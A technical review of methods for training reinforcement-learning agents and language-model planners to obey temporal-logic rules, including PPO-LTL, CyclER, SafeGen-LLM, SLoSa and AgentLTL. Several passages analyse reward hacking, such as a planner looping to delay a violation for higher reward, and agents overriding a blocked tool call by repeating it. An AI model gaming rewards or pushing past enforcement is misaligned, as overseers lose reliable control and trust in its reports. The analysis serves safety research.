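The robot trained for 200,000 steps in ZonesEnv, the world of colored zones, and the car for 100,000 steps in the driving simulator CARLA. Zhang and colleagues repeated each training run with three random seeds. Their baselines include plain PPO; PPO-Shielding, which blocks unsafe actions; and PPO-Lagrangian, which has a multiplier but no temporal rules.

| Method | Wall-hit rate (robot) | Collision rate (car) | Share of route completed (car) |
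|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 3.7% | 0.26 ± 0.12 | 1% |
| PPO-Shielding | 12.0% | 0.27 ± 0.06 | 7% |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 6.0% | 0.23 ± 0.09 | 8% |
| PPO-LTL, stricter limit | 4.3% | 0.14 ± 0.11 | 8% |
| PPO-LTL, looser limit | 4.7% | 0.17 ± 0.15 | 24% |

The clearest gain is in route completion with the looser limit. The stricter version has a collision rate 45% below plain PPO's, but the error ranges overlap. The stricter version also averaged 154 collisions in runs of about 700 steps, while plain PPO averaged 8 in 4,000 steps. These counts are hard to reconcile with the stricter version's lower collision rate.

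In ZonesEnv, plain PPO hit the wall least often. Zhang and colleagues reply that it can't enforce temporal rules, and that PPO-Lagrangian earned its high reward with a violation cost of 56.98. They report no matching figure for PPO-LTL, so we can't tell from the comparison how often the robot entered blue before green. The multiplier had also fallen to 0.005 or less by the end of training, so even a cost of 57 would subtract only about 0.3 from a reward of around 18.

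The ablations tested driving rules about collisions, leaving the track and crossing lane markings, all of which can be judged at a single moment. A variant with only a loose collision limit and no temporal logic completed 27% of the route on average, slightly more than the best PPO-LTL version, though its results varied enormously between seeds. These experiments therefore provide little evidence about whether the method teaches temporal obligations. The method added little to training time, 4% in ZonesEnv and under 1% in CARLA.

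### Restraining bolts

PPO-LTL's car has the automaton's state among its inputs. *Foundations for Restraining Bolts* (De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues, 2018) studies agents that can't perceive the things a rule is about. The name comes from the device that keeps droids in check in *Star Wars*.

One of their examples is a robot that serves drinks and snacks at a party. It receives its own position and the locations of the items and people as input, but it can't recognize anyone or remember who has had what. The host wants each guest to get exactly one drink and one snack, and no minor to get alcohol. A separate component, the bolt, has its own sensors for identity, age and items received. It runs the automaton for the rule and passes the robot the automaton's current state, plus an extra reward when the rule is satisfied. The researchers prove that this is enough for ordinary reinforcement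 learning to find the best policy available to the robot, without anyone describing how the bolt's representation of the world relates to the robot's.

In a simulation with two guests and four deliveries, the robot learned to follow the rule in about a minute. The same bolt also worked on two different players of the video game Breakout, one of which could shoot bricks as well as bounce the ball. Both learned to clear the columns from left to right.

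However, the guests sat in fixed places. The robot never learns anyone's age, so it presumably learned which seat not to bring alcohol to, and would have to learn again if the guests swapped seats. An office agent would face the same problem with a rule that depends on a fraud flag it can't see. The bolt also works through rewards and sets no limit on violations. De Giacomo and colleagues say they don't guarantee compliance even after training, and that some rules may be impossible for a given agent to keep.

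### Why experience cannot settle every rule

For rules about endless runs, a stronger limit applies to every learning method. In *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) proved that a learner can guarantee a near-optimal policy in every environment, with high probability and after a reasonable number of trials, only if the formula is finitary. A formula is finitary if some fixed number of steps is always enough to determine whether a run satisfies it.

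Their argument uses two worlds. In each, the agent starts in a state with two buttons. Pressing one leads to a good state with probability p, pressing the other leads to a bad state with the same probability, and otherwise nothing happens. The worlds differ only in which button is which. The agent should eventually reach the good state, and the best policy does so with certainty by always pressing the correct button.

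Until a press has some effect, the agent can't know which world it is in and can only guess. The chance that N presses all do nothing is (1 − p)^N. To be right with probability 1 − δ, the agent therefore needs at least

N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − p)

presses. For 95% confidence, that is 22 presses if p is 0.1, about 2,300 if p is 0.001, and 2.3 million if p is one in a million. Since the agent doesn't know p, no number of presses is enough in general. The rule "never reach the bad state" has the same problem. *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reached a similar negative result independently, and left open whether some learner might still converge on the best policy given unlimited time.

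The finitary formulas include "a holds for the first 100 steps" and "the report goes out within five steps of the start", but not "every complaint gets a reply" when a run is endless. If the software stops every run after a fixed number of actions, as τ-bench does after 30, every LTLf rule has been either satisfied or violated by then, and the impossibility result no longer applies.

This helps less than it seems to. Suppose an agent presses a wrong button at every step, and each press has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a breach. Only about 0.003% of 30-step runs will contain a breach, so the agent still counts as near-optimal. A company that runs it a million times would see about 30 breaches.

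Yang and colleagues list other ways around the limit. A designer can assume a minimum value for p or accept whatever guarantee the available data supports, even an empty one. A designer can also use a different logic, such as one in which each "always" and "eventually" expires after a random time.

### CyclER: feedback before the rule is satisfied

In practice, learners fail because the reward comes only after a long sequence of correct moves. In Shah and colleagues' running example, an agent in a flat world has to keep visiting red, green and yellow regions while avoiding blue, written as G(F red ∧ F green ∧ F yellow) ∧ G ¬blue. Small purple regions give a bonus. An agent trained on both the bonus and the reward for satisfying the formula soon learns to collect bonuses and ignores the formula.

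Their method, CyclER, rewards partial progress. Before training, it lists every route through the automaton that leads to an accepting state, and every cycle that returns to one. After each episode, it compares the agent's run with all of them and pays out according to the one on which the agent got furthest. Suppose the agent visits red, then green, and then the episode ends:

| Route through the automaton | Steps completed | Reward |
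|---|---|---|
| all three colors at once | 0 of 1 | 0 |
| red, then yellow and green together | 1 of 2 | 1/2 |
| red, then green, then yellow | 2 of 3 | 2/3 |

CyclER uses the last route, so the agent earns 1/3 for each color it visited. It rewards each step only once until the agent reaches an accepting state, so the agent can't collect more by going back and forth.

Agents trained with CyclER reached the accepting state about twice per run in the flat world and also reached it in two robot environments. When the bonus was available, agents trained with a leading earlier method never reached it in any of the three. In the flat world, the CyclER agent collected a bonus of 45, compared with 103 for the earlier method's agent, so it gave up much of the bonus to obey the formula.

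CyclER keeps its multiplier fixed during training. Shah and colleagues prove that a large enough fixed weight on the formula makes the agent prioritize satisfying it, provided there is a gap ε between the best policies for the formula and all others. The weight must exceed (R_max − R_min) / (ε(1 − γ)), where R_max and R_min are the largest and smallest rewards per step. With rewards between 0 and 1, γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.1, the weight must exceed 1,000. Since nobody knows ε in advance, they tuned the weight by trial and error. In one set of tests, agents with weights of 100 and 200 averaged no visits to the accepting state, while those with weights of 300 and 400 averaged about two.

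The partial rewards have the same weakness as the coffee machine in the previous section. An agent that visits red and green and then enters blue keeps its reward of 2/3, which is the same reward an agent gets for stopping after green.

Bozkurt and colleagues make the automaton's transitions gradual, so that a robot nearly inside a region counts as partly there, which gives denser feedback. Their simulator can compute how each small change in movement affects the reward, and learning uses this calculation directly. The method achieved up to twice the returns of ordinary all-or-nothing labels, but the calculation it relies on isn't available for conversations with customers.

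### Applying the method to a language model agent

Several parts of PPO-LTL carry over easily to language model agents. Because an agent's run ends, an LTLf automaton can replace the Büchi automaton. The cost of a run can be 1 if the automaton rejects it and 0 otherwise, so the cost limit is the maximum share of runs that may break the rule. The labelling function is again the hard part.

GRPO also needs a change. PPO-LTL estimates rewards and costs separately, whereas GRPO divides each group's scores by their standard deviation, which can cancel the multiplier λ. Suppose four attempts all complete the task and only the first breaks a rule. If the software subtracts λ from that attempt's reward before GRPO compares the scores, the first attempt's advantage is −1.73 and each of the others' is +0.58, whether λ is 0.1 or 10.

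*Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2026) solves this by standardizing rewards and costs separately, then applying the multipliers. In the example, the first attempt's cost would contribute −0.173 at λ = 0.1 and −17.3 at λ = 10. The paper's method also rescales the weights to add up to 1. It kept agents closer to their limits in a gridworld, a driving benchmark and a mathematical reasoning task.

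A faulty scorer can also disable the multiplier. If the true violation rate is 8% but the labelling function detects only 3%, a limit of 5% appears to be met and λ falls to zero. *Safety as a Budget* (2026) found this problem in models that read images and text. It corrected the scorer with a few hundred labelled responses and kept the multiplier out of the standardization. Harmful responses fell from 8.9% under ordinary GRPO to 4.8%.

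Researchers have already trained language models under other kinds of limits. *HIPO* (2026) maximizes usefulness to the user while keeping average compliance with the system prompt above a threshold. *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents* limits how much compensation a customer service agent hands out. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) comes closer to a rule about whole runs because it limits the share of runs that overspend. It uses a separate multiplier for each budget.

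*CAPO* (Dong, Pryzant and colleagues, 2026) uses multipliers on τ²-bench without training the agent. It rewrites the system prompt, giving more weight to whichever limit the agent currently exceeds, such as the limit on tool calls or needless escalations. It met every limit in all six combinations of three domains and two models, while methods that score prompts with fixed weights did so in at most one. GRPO with fixed penalties also failed to stay within the limits across domains.

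None of these takes its costs from a temporal formula. Ansarifard, Mancanelli and colleagues come closest with a similar kind of network in *Neuro-Symbolic Injection of LTLf Constraints in Autoregressive Reinforcement Learning Policies*. They trained transformers, the type of network behind language models, to imitate recorded runs through a maze-like world, and added a penalty based on the estimated chance that the network's own runs violate an LTLf formula. This improved compliance without much loss of reward, but the penalty's weight is fixed and the networks produce moves rather than text. Elkoussy and Perez train a tool-using language model on temporal rules, but they include compliance in the reward. PPO-LTL's combination of temporal rules and an adjustable multiplier still seems untested on language model agents.

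## SafeGen-LLM: training a language model planner with a plan checker

In *SafeGen-LLM*, Fan, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained language models directly on temporal rules, though for a simpler job than handling refunds. The model reads a description of a small robot task and writes the whole plan at once, without seeing the result of any step. A program then simulates the plan and checks it against the rules. The program has access to every fact and nobody replies, so it never has to judge whether an answer like "sure, whatever" counts as a confirmation.

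The tasks come from four standard planning domains. In Blocksworld a robot restacks blocks, in Ferry a boat carries cars between locations, in Grippers a robot moves objects between rooms, and in Spanner a worker collects spanners and tightens nuts. The problems are small. For example, those in Blocksworld have three to six blocks, and those in Spanner have two nuts.

### Rules about the order of states

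The domains are written in PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language. Each domain lists facts that can be true or false, such as "nut 1 is tight", and actions that change them. Each action has preconditions, so a worker without a spanner can't tighten anything. Gerevini and Long (2006), in *Preferences and Soft Constraints in PDDL3*, added constraints on the whole sequence of states a plan passes through. They had in mind legal constraints and operating procedures, which a plan could physically violate but shouldn't. Their operators include *always*, *sometime*, *at-most-once*, *sometime-before* and, for deadlines, *within*.

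Suppose the worker must tighten nut 1 before nut 2. PDDL3 can express this as

(sometime-before (tightened nut2) (tightened nut1))

which is easy to misread because the later event comes first. Since the worker tightens one nut at a time, it amounts to ¬tight₂ W tight₁, the same form as the refund rule.

Fan and colleagues use *sometime-before* for blocks and ferries, but they write the nut rule with *always* and an "if … then", requiring that in every state, if nut 2 is tight, nut 1 is tight too. This works because nuts stay tight, so each state shows which nuts have been tightened. The order database in the refund example had no record of the customer's confirmation, so that rule needed a separate automaton state.

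### Learning from verified plans

Training starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce example answers. To create these examples, Fan and colleagues used OPTIC, a conventional planning program that searches for solutions, to solve hundreds of problems in each domain. They kept only the solutions that passed VAL, which checks plans against preconditions, constraints and goals.

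The second training stage, GRPO, generates eight plans per problem and checks them with VAL. The problems get harder as training goes on. GRPO would have had little to learn from starting from the original model, because Qwen3-14B solved at most 2% of the problems in any domain before fine-tuning, and 90% of its Blocksworld plans were in an unusable format.

### Scoring a failed plan

The reward depends mainly on how a plan fails:

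| Outcome | Reward |
|---|---|
| The plan has a format error | −1 |
| It violates a temporal constraint | −0.9 to −0.6 |
| An action's preconditions don't hold | −0.6 to −0.3 |
| It runs safely but misses the goal | −0.4 to −0.1 |
| It reaches the goal and keeps every rule | +1 |

Within a range from r⁻ to r⁺, the reward is

r = r⁻ + (r⁺ − r⁻) × ρ

where ρ measures how far the plan got. For a plan that misses the goal, ρ is the fraction of goal conditions it satisfies. For either kind of violation, ρ = t / L, where t is the step of the first violation and L is the length of OPTIC's plan for the same problem. If OPTIC needed 10 actions and the model's plan breaks a constraint at step 4, then ρ is 0.4 and the reward is −0.9 + 0.3 × 0.4 = −0.78.

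Fan and colleagues call this a reward machine, but it is a graded score for a finished plan, not an automaton that gives rewards during a run. A plan that breaks a constraint is supposed to score below every safe plan, even if it reaches the goal. This avoids the earlier problem with reward machines, where an agent that skipped the customer's confirmation could outscore one that asked and stopped.

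Dividing by the length of OPTIC's plan prevents the model from getting a higher reward just by writing a shorter plan. If the software divided by the length of the model's own plan, a two-step plan that broke a constraint at step 2 would get ρ = 1 and the highest reward in its range, −0.6. When OPTIC's plan has 10 steps (L = 10), the same two-step plan gets −0.84.

The planner could still exploit the reward in another way, because later violations receive higher rewards than earlier ones. A plan that picks up a block and puts it back four times, then breaks the constraint at step 9, would receive −0.63. This is higher than the −0.78 for a plan that makes real progress but breaks the constraint at step 4. The formula for ρ also has no stated cap, so a violation at step 15 would give ρ = 1.5 and a reward of −0.45. That is above the range for constraint violations and higher than the reward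 for many precondition failures.

How much this matters depends on the other attempts in the group. Suppose four attempts all break a constraint, at steps 2, 4, 6 and 8. Fan and colleagues' version of GRPO subtracts the group's mean without dividing by the standard deviation, so the advantages are only −0.09, −0.03, +0.03 and +0.09. The usual division would change them to −1.34, −0.45, +0.45 and +1.34, which would strongly encourage the model to delay breaking the constraint. If one attempt succeeds, its reward of +1 makes these differences small by comparison. Most attempts did succeed after fine-tuning, so the flaw was probably harmless here, but it could do damage with a constraint that the model almost never satisfies.

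The ranges for precondition failures and missed goals also overlap, although the paper says they must not. A plan that becomes impossible to carry out at step 9 of 10 gets −0.33, while a safe plan that achieves none of its goals gets −0.4.

### Results by stage

Here are the results for Qwen3-14B, in percent of 50 test problems per domain:

| Domain | Success, untrained | Success, fine-tuned | Success, after GRPO | Constraint violations, fine-tuned | Constraint violations, after GRPO |
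|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 2 | 70 | 88 | 2 | 0 |
| Ferry | 0 | 86 | 96 | 10 | 0 |
| Grippers | 2 | 92 | 98 | 4 | 2 |
| Spanner | 0 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |

Fine-tuning raised average success from 1% to 87%, and GRPO raised it to 95.5%. During GRPO, violations fell from 8 plans out of 200 to 1. They also fell from 13 to 4 for the smaller Llama-8B, so the effect is probably real, though small in absolute terms. However, VAL stops at the first error, so a plan that fails a precondition at step 3 and would have broken a constraint at step 8 counts only as a precondition failure.

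It is harder to tell whether GRPO was necessary, because the SafeGen-LLM paper doesn't compare it with longer fine-tuning. The paper is also inconsistent about the training data. According to the main text, each stage had its own 500 problems per domain, but according to the appendix, both stages shared 500. *On the Generalization Gap in LLM Planning* (Belcamino, Attolino and colleagues, 2026) makes the missing comparison on planning problems without temporal constraints. A model with 1.7 billion parameters reached 83% after three rounds of fine-tuning, and about 80% after one round of fine-tuning and half a round of GRPO with VAL as the scorer. Each GRPO round took roughly five times as long as a fine-tuning round.

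Fan and colleagues also conclude that small trained models can beat much larger commercial ones. They compared their models with GPT-5 Nano, which solved 18% of the Blocksworld problems and 20% of the Ferry problems, but 94% of the Grippers problems. In a separate speed test, they used complex problems chosen to strain conventional planners. The larger GPT-5.2 solved all 48 in Blocksworld and all 48 in Grippers, while OPTIC solved only 46% and 65% of them within five minutes. OPTIC's low success rate is the argument for using a language model as a planner at all. But these problems were also too hard for the trained models, which were tested on small problems that OPTIC had already solved. It is unclear whether the speed-test problems included temporal constraints.

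The number of constraints may matter as much as the size of the problem. In *LexiCon*, Mantenoglou, Hazra and colleagues (2025) gave models planning problems with 1 to 10 PDDL3 constraints, translated into English. In Blocksworld, OpenAI's o3 found the shortest valid plan for 76% of problems with one constraint, 30% with three and none with ten. Newer models would presumably do better, but an office manual can have dozens of constraints, while the example problems in *SafeGen-LLM* have only a few each.

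### Plain language and second attempts

The models had seen only PDDL in training. When Fan and colleagues gave Qwen3-14B the same problems in English, average success fell from 95.5% to 84%, and constraint violations rose from 1 plan in 200 to 8 in 200. The English came from templates that spell out each constraint in full, for instance that block b1 must have been on the table at some point before block b2 is put there. People write real manuals less carefully, so 84% is probably optimistic for the rules in them.

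They also combined the model with SafePilot, which makes a language model retry after a failed check. According to Xu, Liu and Kong (2026), SafePilot tells the model which steps followed the rules, which broke them and why. The model then rewrites the whole plan until a version passes or the attempts run out.

| Qwen3-14B | Success alone | Success with SafePilot | Average attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
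| Untrained | 1% | 25% | 4.13 |
| After GRPO | 95.5% | 97.5% | 1.16 |

The untrained model never produced a valid plan in Ferry or Spanner, even with the feedback. For the trained model, retrying fixed about four plans out of 200.

Fan and colleagues write that this combination can guarantee safety. The guarantee comes from the checker, which would reject an untrained model's unsafe plans just as reliably. Training makes the model much more likely to produce a plan that the checker accepts. The guarantee covers only the rules as they are written in the checker. SafePilot, for example, uses a language model to translate English rules into logic, so it enforces the wrong rule if the translation is wrong.

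### New problems, familiar domains

*SafeGen-LLM* claims that its models generalize to new safety properties in various domains. It defines cross-domain generalization as producing safe and successful plans in every domain of a given collection. The experiments use the four training domains as that collection and test the models on 50 new problems from each. The results therefore support the narrower claim that the models can handle new starting positions and goals under kinds of rules familiar from training.

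Even that may overstate how much the models rely on the rules. With two nuts, a model that always starts with nut 1 satisfies the example rule without using it. The paper doesn't report how often the required order changes between problems. An easy test would be to reverse the order in the rule and leave the rest of the problem unchanged.

Belcamino and colleagues ran the missing test on unseen domains, though without temporal constraints. Their model, trained on ten domains, solved about 80% of new problems in those domains but none of 500 problems in two unseen ones. Adding GRPO with VAL as the scorer made no difference. The model's plans there were well formed and broke relatively few preconditions, but they looped without ever reaching the goal. A planner like this could have a low violation rate simply because it makes no progress toward the goal. The researchers caution that they used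 one small model and only two unseen domains, and that transfer may need a much wider range of training domains.

### SLoSa: rules that change the plan

*SLoSa* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by an overlapping group, looks more closely at the training examples. The model learns little from a rule that the obvious plan already satisfies. So for each problem, a planner first finds a plan with no rule in place, and the software then adds a rule that this plan breaks. If the planner can find another plan that follows the rule, the problem goes into the training set.

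To see whether this matters, they fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on three equally large sets of correct plans, without GRPO, and tested each version on 200 problems:

| Training plans | Plans that reached the goal | Of these, broke a rule |
|---|---|---|
| No rules | 35 | 28 |
| Rules, half of which change the plan | 112 | 6 |
| Rules that always change the plan | 119 | 1 |

Including rules in the training data clearly makes a large difference. The gain from choosing only rules that change the plan is less certain because it rests on five plans.

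GRPO then raised success from 59% to 70.5% for this model, and from 67% to 76% for Qwen3-14B. It reduced the number of impossible actions, but almost none of the gain came from better rule-keeping. Fine-tuning had already nearly eliminated constraint violations, which went from 3 plans in 600 to 1 across the three models in the study. As in *SafeGen-LLM*, some violations may be hidden, because the checker tests the temporal rules only if the whole plan can run, and about a quarter of the plans still couldn't.

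SLoSa also repairs the reward. Its ranges no longer overlap, and it ranks precondition failures below constraint violations, on the grounds that a plan that can't run has no complete sequence of states to check. Instead of counting steps, it has a planner work out how many actions the goal still requires. If the shortest plan from the start takes d₀ actions and the shortest plan from the point of failure takes d₁, progress is essentially

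φ = (d₀ − d₁) / (d₀ + d₁)

which the software rescales to the range for that kind of failure. For a constraint violation, the range is −0.6 to −0.4. With d₀ = 10, picking up a block and putting it back four times leaves d₁ at 10, so φ is 0 and the reward is −0.50 however long the plan delays its violation. A plan that breaks the rule with four actions to go gets about −0.46. Xu and colleagues didn't test the old reward against the new one, so how much this helped is unknown. It also depends on a planner that can solve the rest of the task from any point, which a refund conversation doesn't have.

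Qwen3-14B's 76% is well below its 95.5% in *SafeGen-LLM*, but the two figures aren't directly comparable because SLoSa used different problems, fine-tuned on a quarter as many, and wrote half of its training prompts in plain language. Allowing up to three attempts with feedback under SafePilot raised Llama-8B's score only from 74% to 77.5%, fixing 7 of its 52 failed plans.

Two much larger models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, solved 26.5% and 31% of the same problems, but they had to answer without writing out any reasoning first, which makes planning much harder. In *LexiCon*, models without a reasoning phase usually failed on problems with more than one constraint, while reasoning models often solved problems with a few. Both large models broke temporal rules in at most 0.5% of their plans, and most of their failures came from impossible actions.

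Xu and colleagues also applied the method to two household simulators, but they trained a separate model for each, so they haven't tested transfer to an unfamiliar domain. They then ran Blocksworld on a real robot arm. The checker accepted 19 of 30 plans from the model trained with GRPO, and the arm completed 14 of those. In the other five, it placed a block badly or couldn't reach the top of the stack.

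VAL can't predict such failures because it checks plans as if every action had exactly its listed effects. *EvoPlan* (2026) instead applies its temporal rules to measurements of what the robot and its surroundings actually do. An agent that handles refunds needs a similar check, because a plan written in advance can't determine whether the customer will say yes.

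## AgentLTL: training a tool-using agent on its rule-following score

AgentLTL comes closer to the office case than SafeGen-LLM or GLARE. SafeGen-LLM's planner writes its whole plan before anything happens, whereas an agent has to keep to its rules while tool results come in. GLARE trains an agent, but on household chores with no rules to break. In AgentLTL, Elkoussy and Perez had a small language model carry out stated procedures by calling tools, and based half of its reward on how well the finished trace followed the procedure.

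### Rules about every item in a list

The rule language starts from simple facts about tool calls. *Called(refund)* is true if the agent ever issued a refund, *CalledN* compares the number of calls with a target, and *CalledWith* checks a call's arguments. *InOrder* requires a list of calls to occur in sequence. Designers can combine these with the temporal operators and add their own true-or-false tests.

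The main addition to LTLf is quantifiers, which apply a rule to every item in a list taken from the trace. In the notation used earlier, a designer could write

∀x ∈ refunded orders: ¬refund(x) W confirm(x)

The software automatically makes a separate copy of the refund rule for each refunded order, such as 1182 or 1190, and checks each copy on its own. If the agent refunded nothing, there are no copies to check, and the rule counts as satisfied.

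This formula may not work as intended. The paper's definitions evaluate facts such as *CalledWith* over the whole trace instead of at the current step. Read literally, they would let a confirmation that arrives after the refund satisfy the rule. The benchmark avoids this problem because its ordering rules use predicates with the order built in, such as *Before(confirm, refund)*. That predicate is true if the first confirmation precedes the first refund, and false if either call never happens. The rule therefore treats a correctly refused refund as a violation. It also allows an agent to issue two refunds after asking for confirmation only once.

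### Six layers and one score

Each task in the benchmark has one correct trace, and software generates the rules from it in six layers:

| Layer | What a rule checks | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | The agent took the right branch and avoided the forbidden one | 2 |
| L2 | Arguments stated in the prompt are right | 1.5 |
| L3 | The whole sequence of calls is in order | 4 |
| L4 | Two particular calls are in order | 3 |
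| L5 | The number of calls to a tool is right | 3 |
| L6 | All arguments are right, including computed ones | 1 |

The compliance score is

C = 1 − (weight of the broken rules) / (weight of all rules)

Suppose a refund task has four rules. The agent must identify the customer, look up the order and issue the refund in that sequence (weight 4). It must issue exactly one refund (weight 3), use the refund tool and not the exchange tool (weight 2), and name order 1182 (weight 1.5). The weights total 10.5. An agent that issues the refund before looking up the order breaks only the first rule and scores 1 − 4/10.5 = 0.62. An agent that follows the sequence but refunds order 1190 breaks only the last rule and scores 1 − 1.5/10.5 = 0.86.

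Most offices would consider the second mistake worse. Elkoussy and Perez gave exact arguments the lowest weight because, in their benchmark, one early arithmetic error makes many later arguments wrong. Anyone who reuses the score for real work would need to choose new weights.

None of the six layers uses "until" or a deadline, although the language can express both. The experiments therefore test ordering, counts, branching and arguments, but not persistence rules like the legal hold.

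### Right answers in the wrong order

The benchmark's twelve templates are patterns of work, such as loops, branches and searches through a graph. The tools do simple integer arithmetic under names like tool_a, so a model can't guess the procedure from the names. In one template, the agent fetches a list of numbers, sends the even ones to tool_b and the odd ones to tool_c, and adds up the results with tool_d. Correct traces have 2 to 50 calls.

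Elkoussy and Perez tested seven untrained models, with 360 runs each:

| Model | Whole sequence in order | Compliance | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 62% | 0.909 | 99% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 69% | 0.874 | 43% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 45% | 0.831 | 83% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 29% | 0.789 | 51% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 15% | 0.735 | 94% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 11% | 0.617 | 33% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 12% | 0.596 | 56% |

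Every model scored lowest on global ordering (L3), partly because one misplaced call among 50 fails the check. But the rules about single pairs of calls (L4) came second-worst for all seven models, and they accounted for 55% to 77% of the lost weight. In MANTRA, by contrast, calls in the wrong order made up only 2% of failed checks. AgentLTL's procedures reuse the same few tools and prescribe the position of every call, which gives models many more chances to make ordering mistakes.

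The table also shows that an average score is a poor guide to how many runs followed every rule. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 0.735 but passed the sequence check in only 15% of its runs, so at most about 15% can have followed every rule.

The same model answered correctly 94% of the time, so most of its correct answers came from non-compliant traces. It also passed 96% of the exact-argument checks. An agent can hardly supply the right argument before the result it depends on has arrived, so the order of most misplaced calls probably made no difference to the answer. Elkoussy and Perez report that models often batched calls that the procedure lists one after another.

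With arithmetic tools, ignoring the stated order is harmless when the result doesn't depend on it. Issuing a refund without asking the customer to confirm also usually turns out fine, because most customers who request a refund want one. A model that ignores the stated order whenever the result doesn't depend on it would therefore skip steps like this confirmation.

### Warning the agent or ending the run

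The same rules can block calls during a run. In the mode called "block-and-warn", the software stops a violating call and tells the agent why. If the agent's next call is identical, the software treats this as a deliberate override and lets it through, which makes this mode weaker than the shields discussed later. The other mode, "soft-block", has no override and ends the run after three violations of the same rule. Here are the changes compared with no enforcement, with accuracy in percentage points:

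| Model | Compliance, warn | Compliance, end run | Accuracy, warn | Accuracy, end run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | −0.013 | +0.028 | −14.7 | −7.8 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | −0.045 | −0.075 | −3.0 | −1.4 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | +0.060 | −0.107 | −6.1 | −23.1 |
| Gemma-4-31B | +0.172 | +0.088 | +40.3 | −0.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | +0.088 | +0.004 | −23.3 | −30.0 |
| Gemma-4-26B | +0.100 | +0.006 | −2.5 | −5.0 |
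| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | +0.271 | −0.066 | +23.0 | −23.1 |

Warnings raised compliance for five of the seven models. Agents insisted on a blocked call at most about 4% of the time for any layer.

Ending the run lowered compliance for three of the seven models and did worse than warnings for six. (The paper's text says it was the worst setting for four models, but its table shows three.) This is because a run that ends early also fails every rule about calls it never reached. Suppose a procedure has six steps and, after finishing the first three, the agent tries three times to skip to step five. The run stops with three steps done, and the score counts the missing calls as broken sequence, pair and count rules. With warnings alone, the agent could have gone back and finished. DeepSeek-V4-Flash took the right branch in 65% of checks without enforcement and in 21% when the software could end its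 runs.

A compliance score that also counts unfinished work will penalize stopping an agent that keeps trying to issue an unconfirmed refund. This is strange, because stopping the agent is often the right thing to do. For prohibitions, it would make sense to report compliance and unfinished work separately.

Elkoussy and Perez report that warnings raised accuracy by about 2 points on average. All of that gain came from two models, and the other five became less accurate. DeepSeek-V4-Pro fell from 94% to 71%, probably because the software blocked harmless reorderings and the model recovered badly. The models that improved also had help that an office agent wouldn't get, because the rules come from the correct trace and so each warning hints at what to do next.

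### Training on the score

Elkoussy and Perez trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a model with 4 billion parameters, on 300 short tasks from 15 simplified templates. Most tasks need three to seven tool calls, and the model has only four tools. Some tasks include an unrelated extra call at the start or end to discourage the model from memorizing sequences. They used GRPO for one pass through the tasks, sampling 16 attempts at each, or 4,800 in total. This took about 13 days on one desktop machine.

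The reward for an attempt is

R = 0.5 C + 0.25 A + 0.25 e^(−d)

where C is the compliance score and A is 1 for a correct answer, 0.1 for a wrong answer in the right format, and 0 otherwise. The last term measures closeness to the correct trace. The distance d adds 1 for each missing, extra or wrong tool call and 0.5 for each right call with wrong arguments.

An attempt that follows the correct trace exactly but reports the wrong number gets 0.5 + 0.025 + 0.25 = 0.775. One that reports the right number but leaves out two calls, with a compliance score of 0.6, gets 0.3 + 0.25 + 0.034 = 0.584. The reward therefore favors following the procedure over skipping steps and happening to get the right answer, whereas an answer-only reward would score the second attempt higher.

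| Test set (tasks) | Compliance | Correct answers | Average tool calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained patterns, new numbers (83) | 0.564 → 0.850 | 4.8% → 67.5% | 5.1 → 5.0 |
| The same with extra calls (100) | 0.619 → 0.769 | 12.0% → 46.0% | 6.2 → 5.6 |
| Unseen patterns (39) | 0.628 → 0.803 | 7.7% → 46.2% | 6.3 → 5.8 |
| Unseen tool names (39) | 0.647 → 0.772 | 23.1% → 61.5% | 5.2 → 5.7 |
| Full benchmark (360) | 0.562 → 0.775 | 13.4% → 57.2% | 50.5 → 9.1 |

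These are large gains. On the full benchmark, the trained model's compliance is close to that of the untrained Gemma-4-31B, which is almost eight times its size. Training also improved the model's performance when the tools had descriptive names like "verify_checksum", so the improvement wasn't limited to placeholder names like "tool_a".

Much of the improvement on the full benchmark comes from the model no longer cycling through the tools without making progress. The untrained model made about 50 calls per task and broke ordering rules as it cycled. The trained model averaged 9.1 calls, which may be too few. According to the paper's rough figures, correct traces need at least 10 calls at the third of five difficulty levels, at least 20 at the fourth and up to 50 at the fifth. The model was trained on tasks with at most eight calls, so it has probably learned to stop early on some of the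 longer ones. The four smaller test sets are better evidence about rule-following, because the number of calls hardly changed there.

The "unseen" patterns are also fairly familiar. One is a loop that stops at a target and the other is a series of branches, and the training tasks contain loops and branches in other arrangements. Elkoussy and Perez consider their strongest evidence of transfer to be the "no-coverage" part of the benchmark, which shares neither its structure nor its special tools with the training tasks. Accuracy there rose from 13.3% to 46.7%, but that part has only one template.

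Some patterns didn't improve. Nested loops with branches inside them stayed at 0% correct after training. On a simpler nested loop that was in the training set, accuracy fell from six correct out of seven to one, and compliance fell from 0.956 to 0.560. Elkoussy and Perez explain that the untrained model wrote very short traces that passed almost vacuously. But such traces seem unlikely to produce six exactly correct numbers, since the answers depend on tool results. With only seven tasks, the drop may be partly chance, but training may also have damaged an ability the model already had.

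### Did the compliance reward do the work?

Training on the combined reward improved compliance, but the paper includes no run without the compliance term, so the results don't show how much that term contributed. According to the appendix, all three parts of the reward rose together during training. Elkoussy and Perez argue that this rules out one kind of cheating, in which the model earns compliance points with valid but useless traces.

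The joint rise doesn't show how much each of the three causes contributed. The closeness term already penalizes missing and misplaced calls. Training on the answer term alone might also have raised compliance, since a model usually has to make the right calls to get the right number. Two more runs would help settle this, one with only the answer term and one with the answer and closeness terms.

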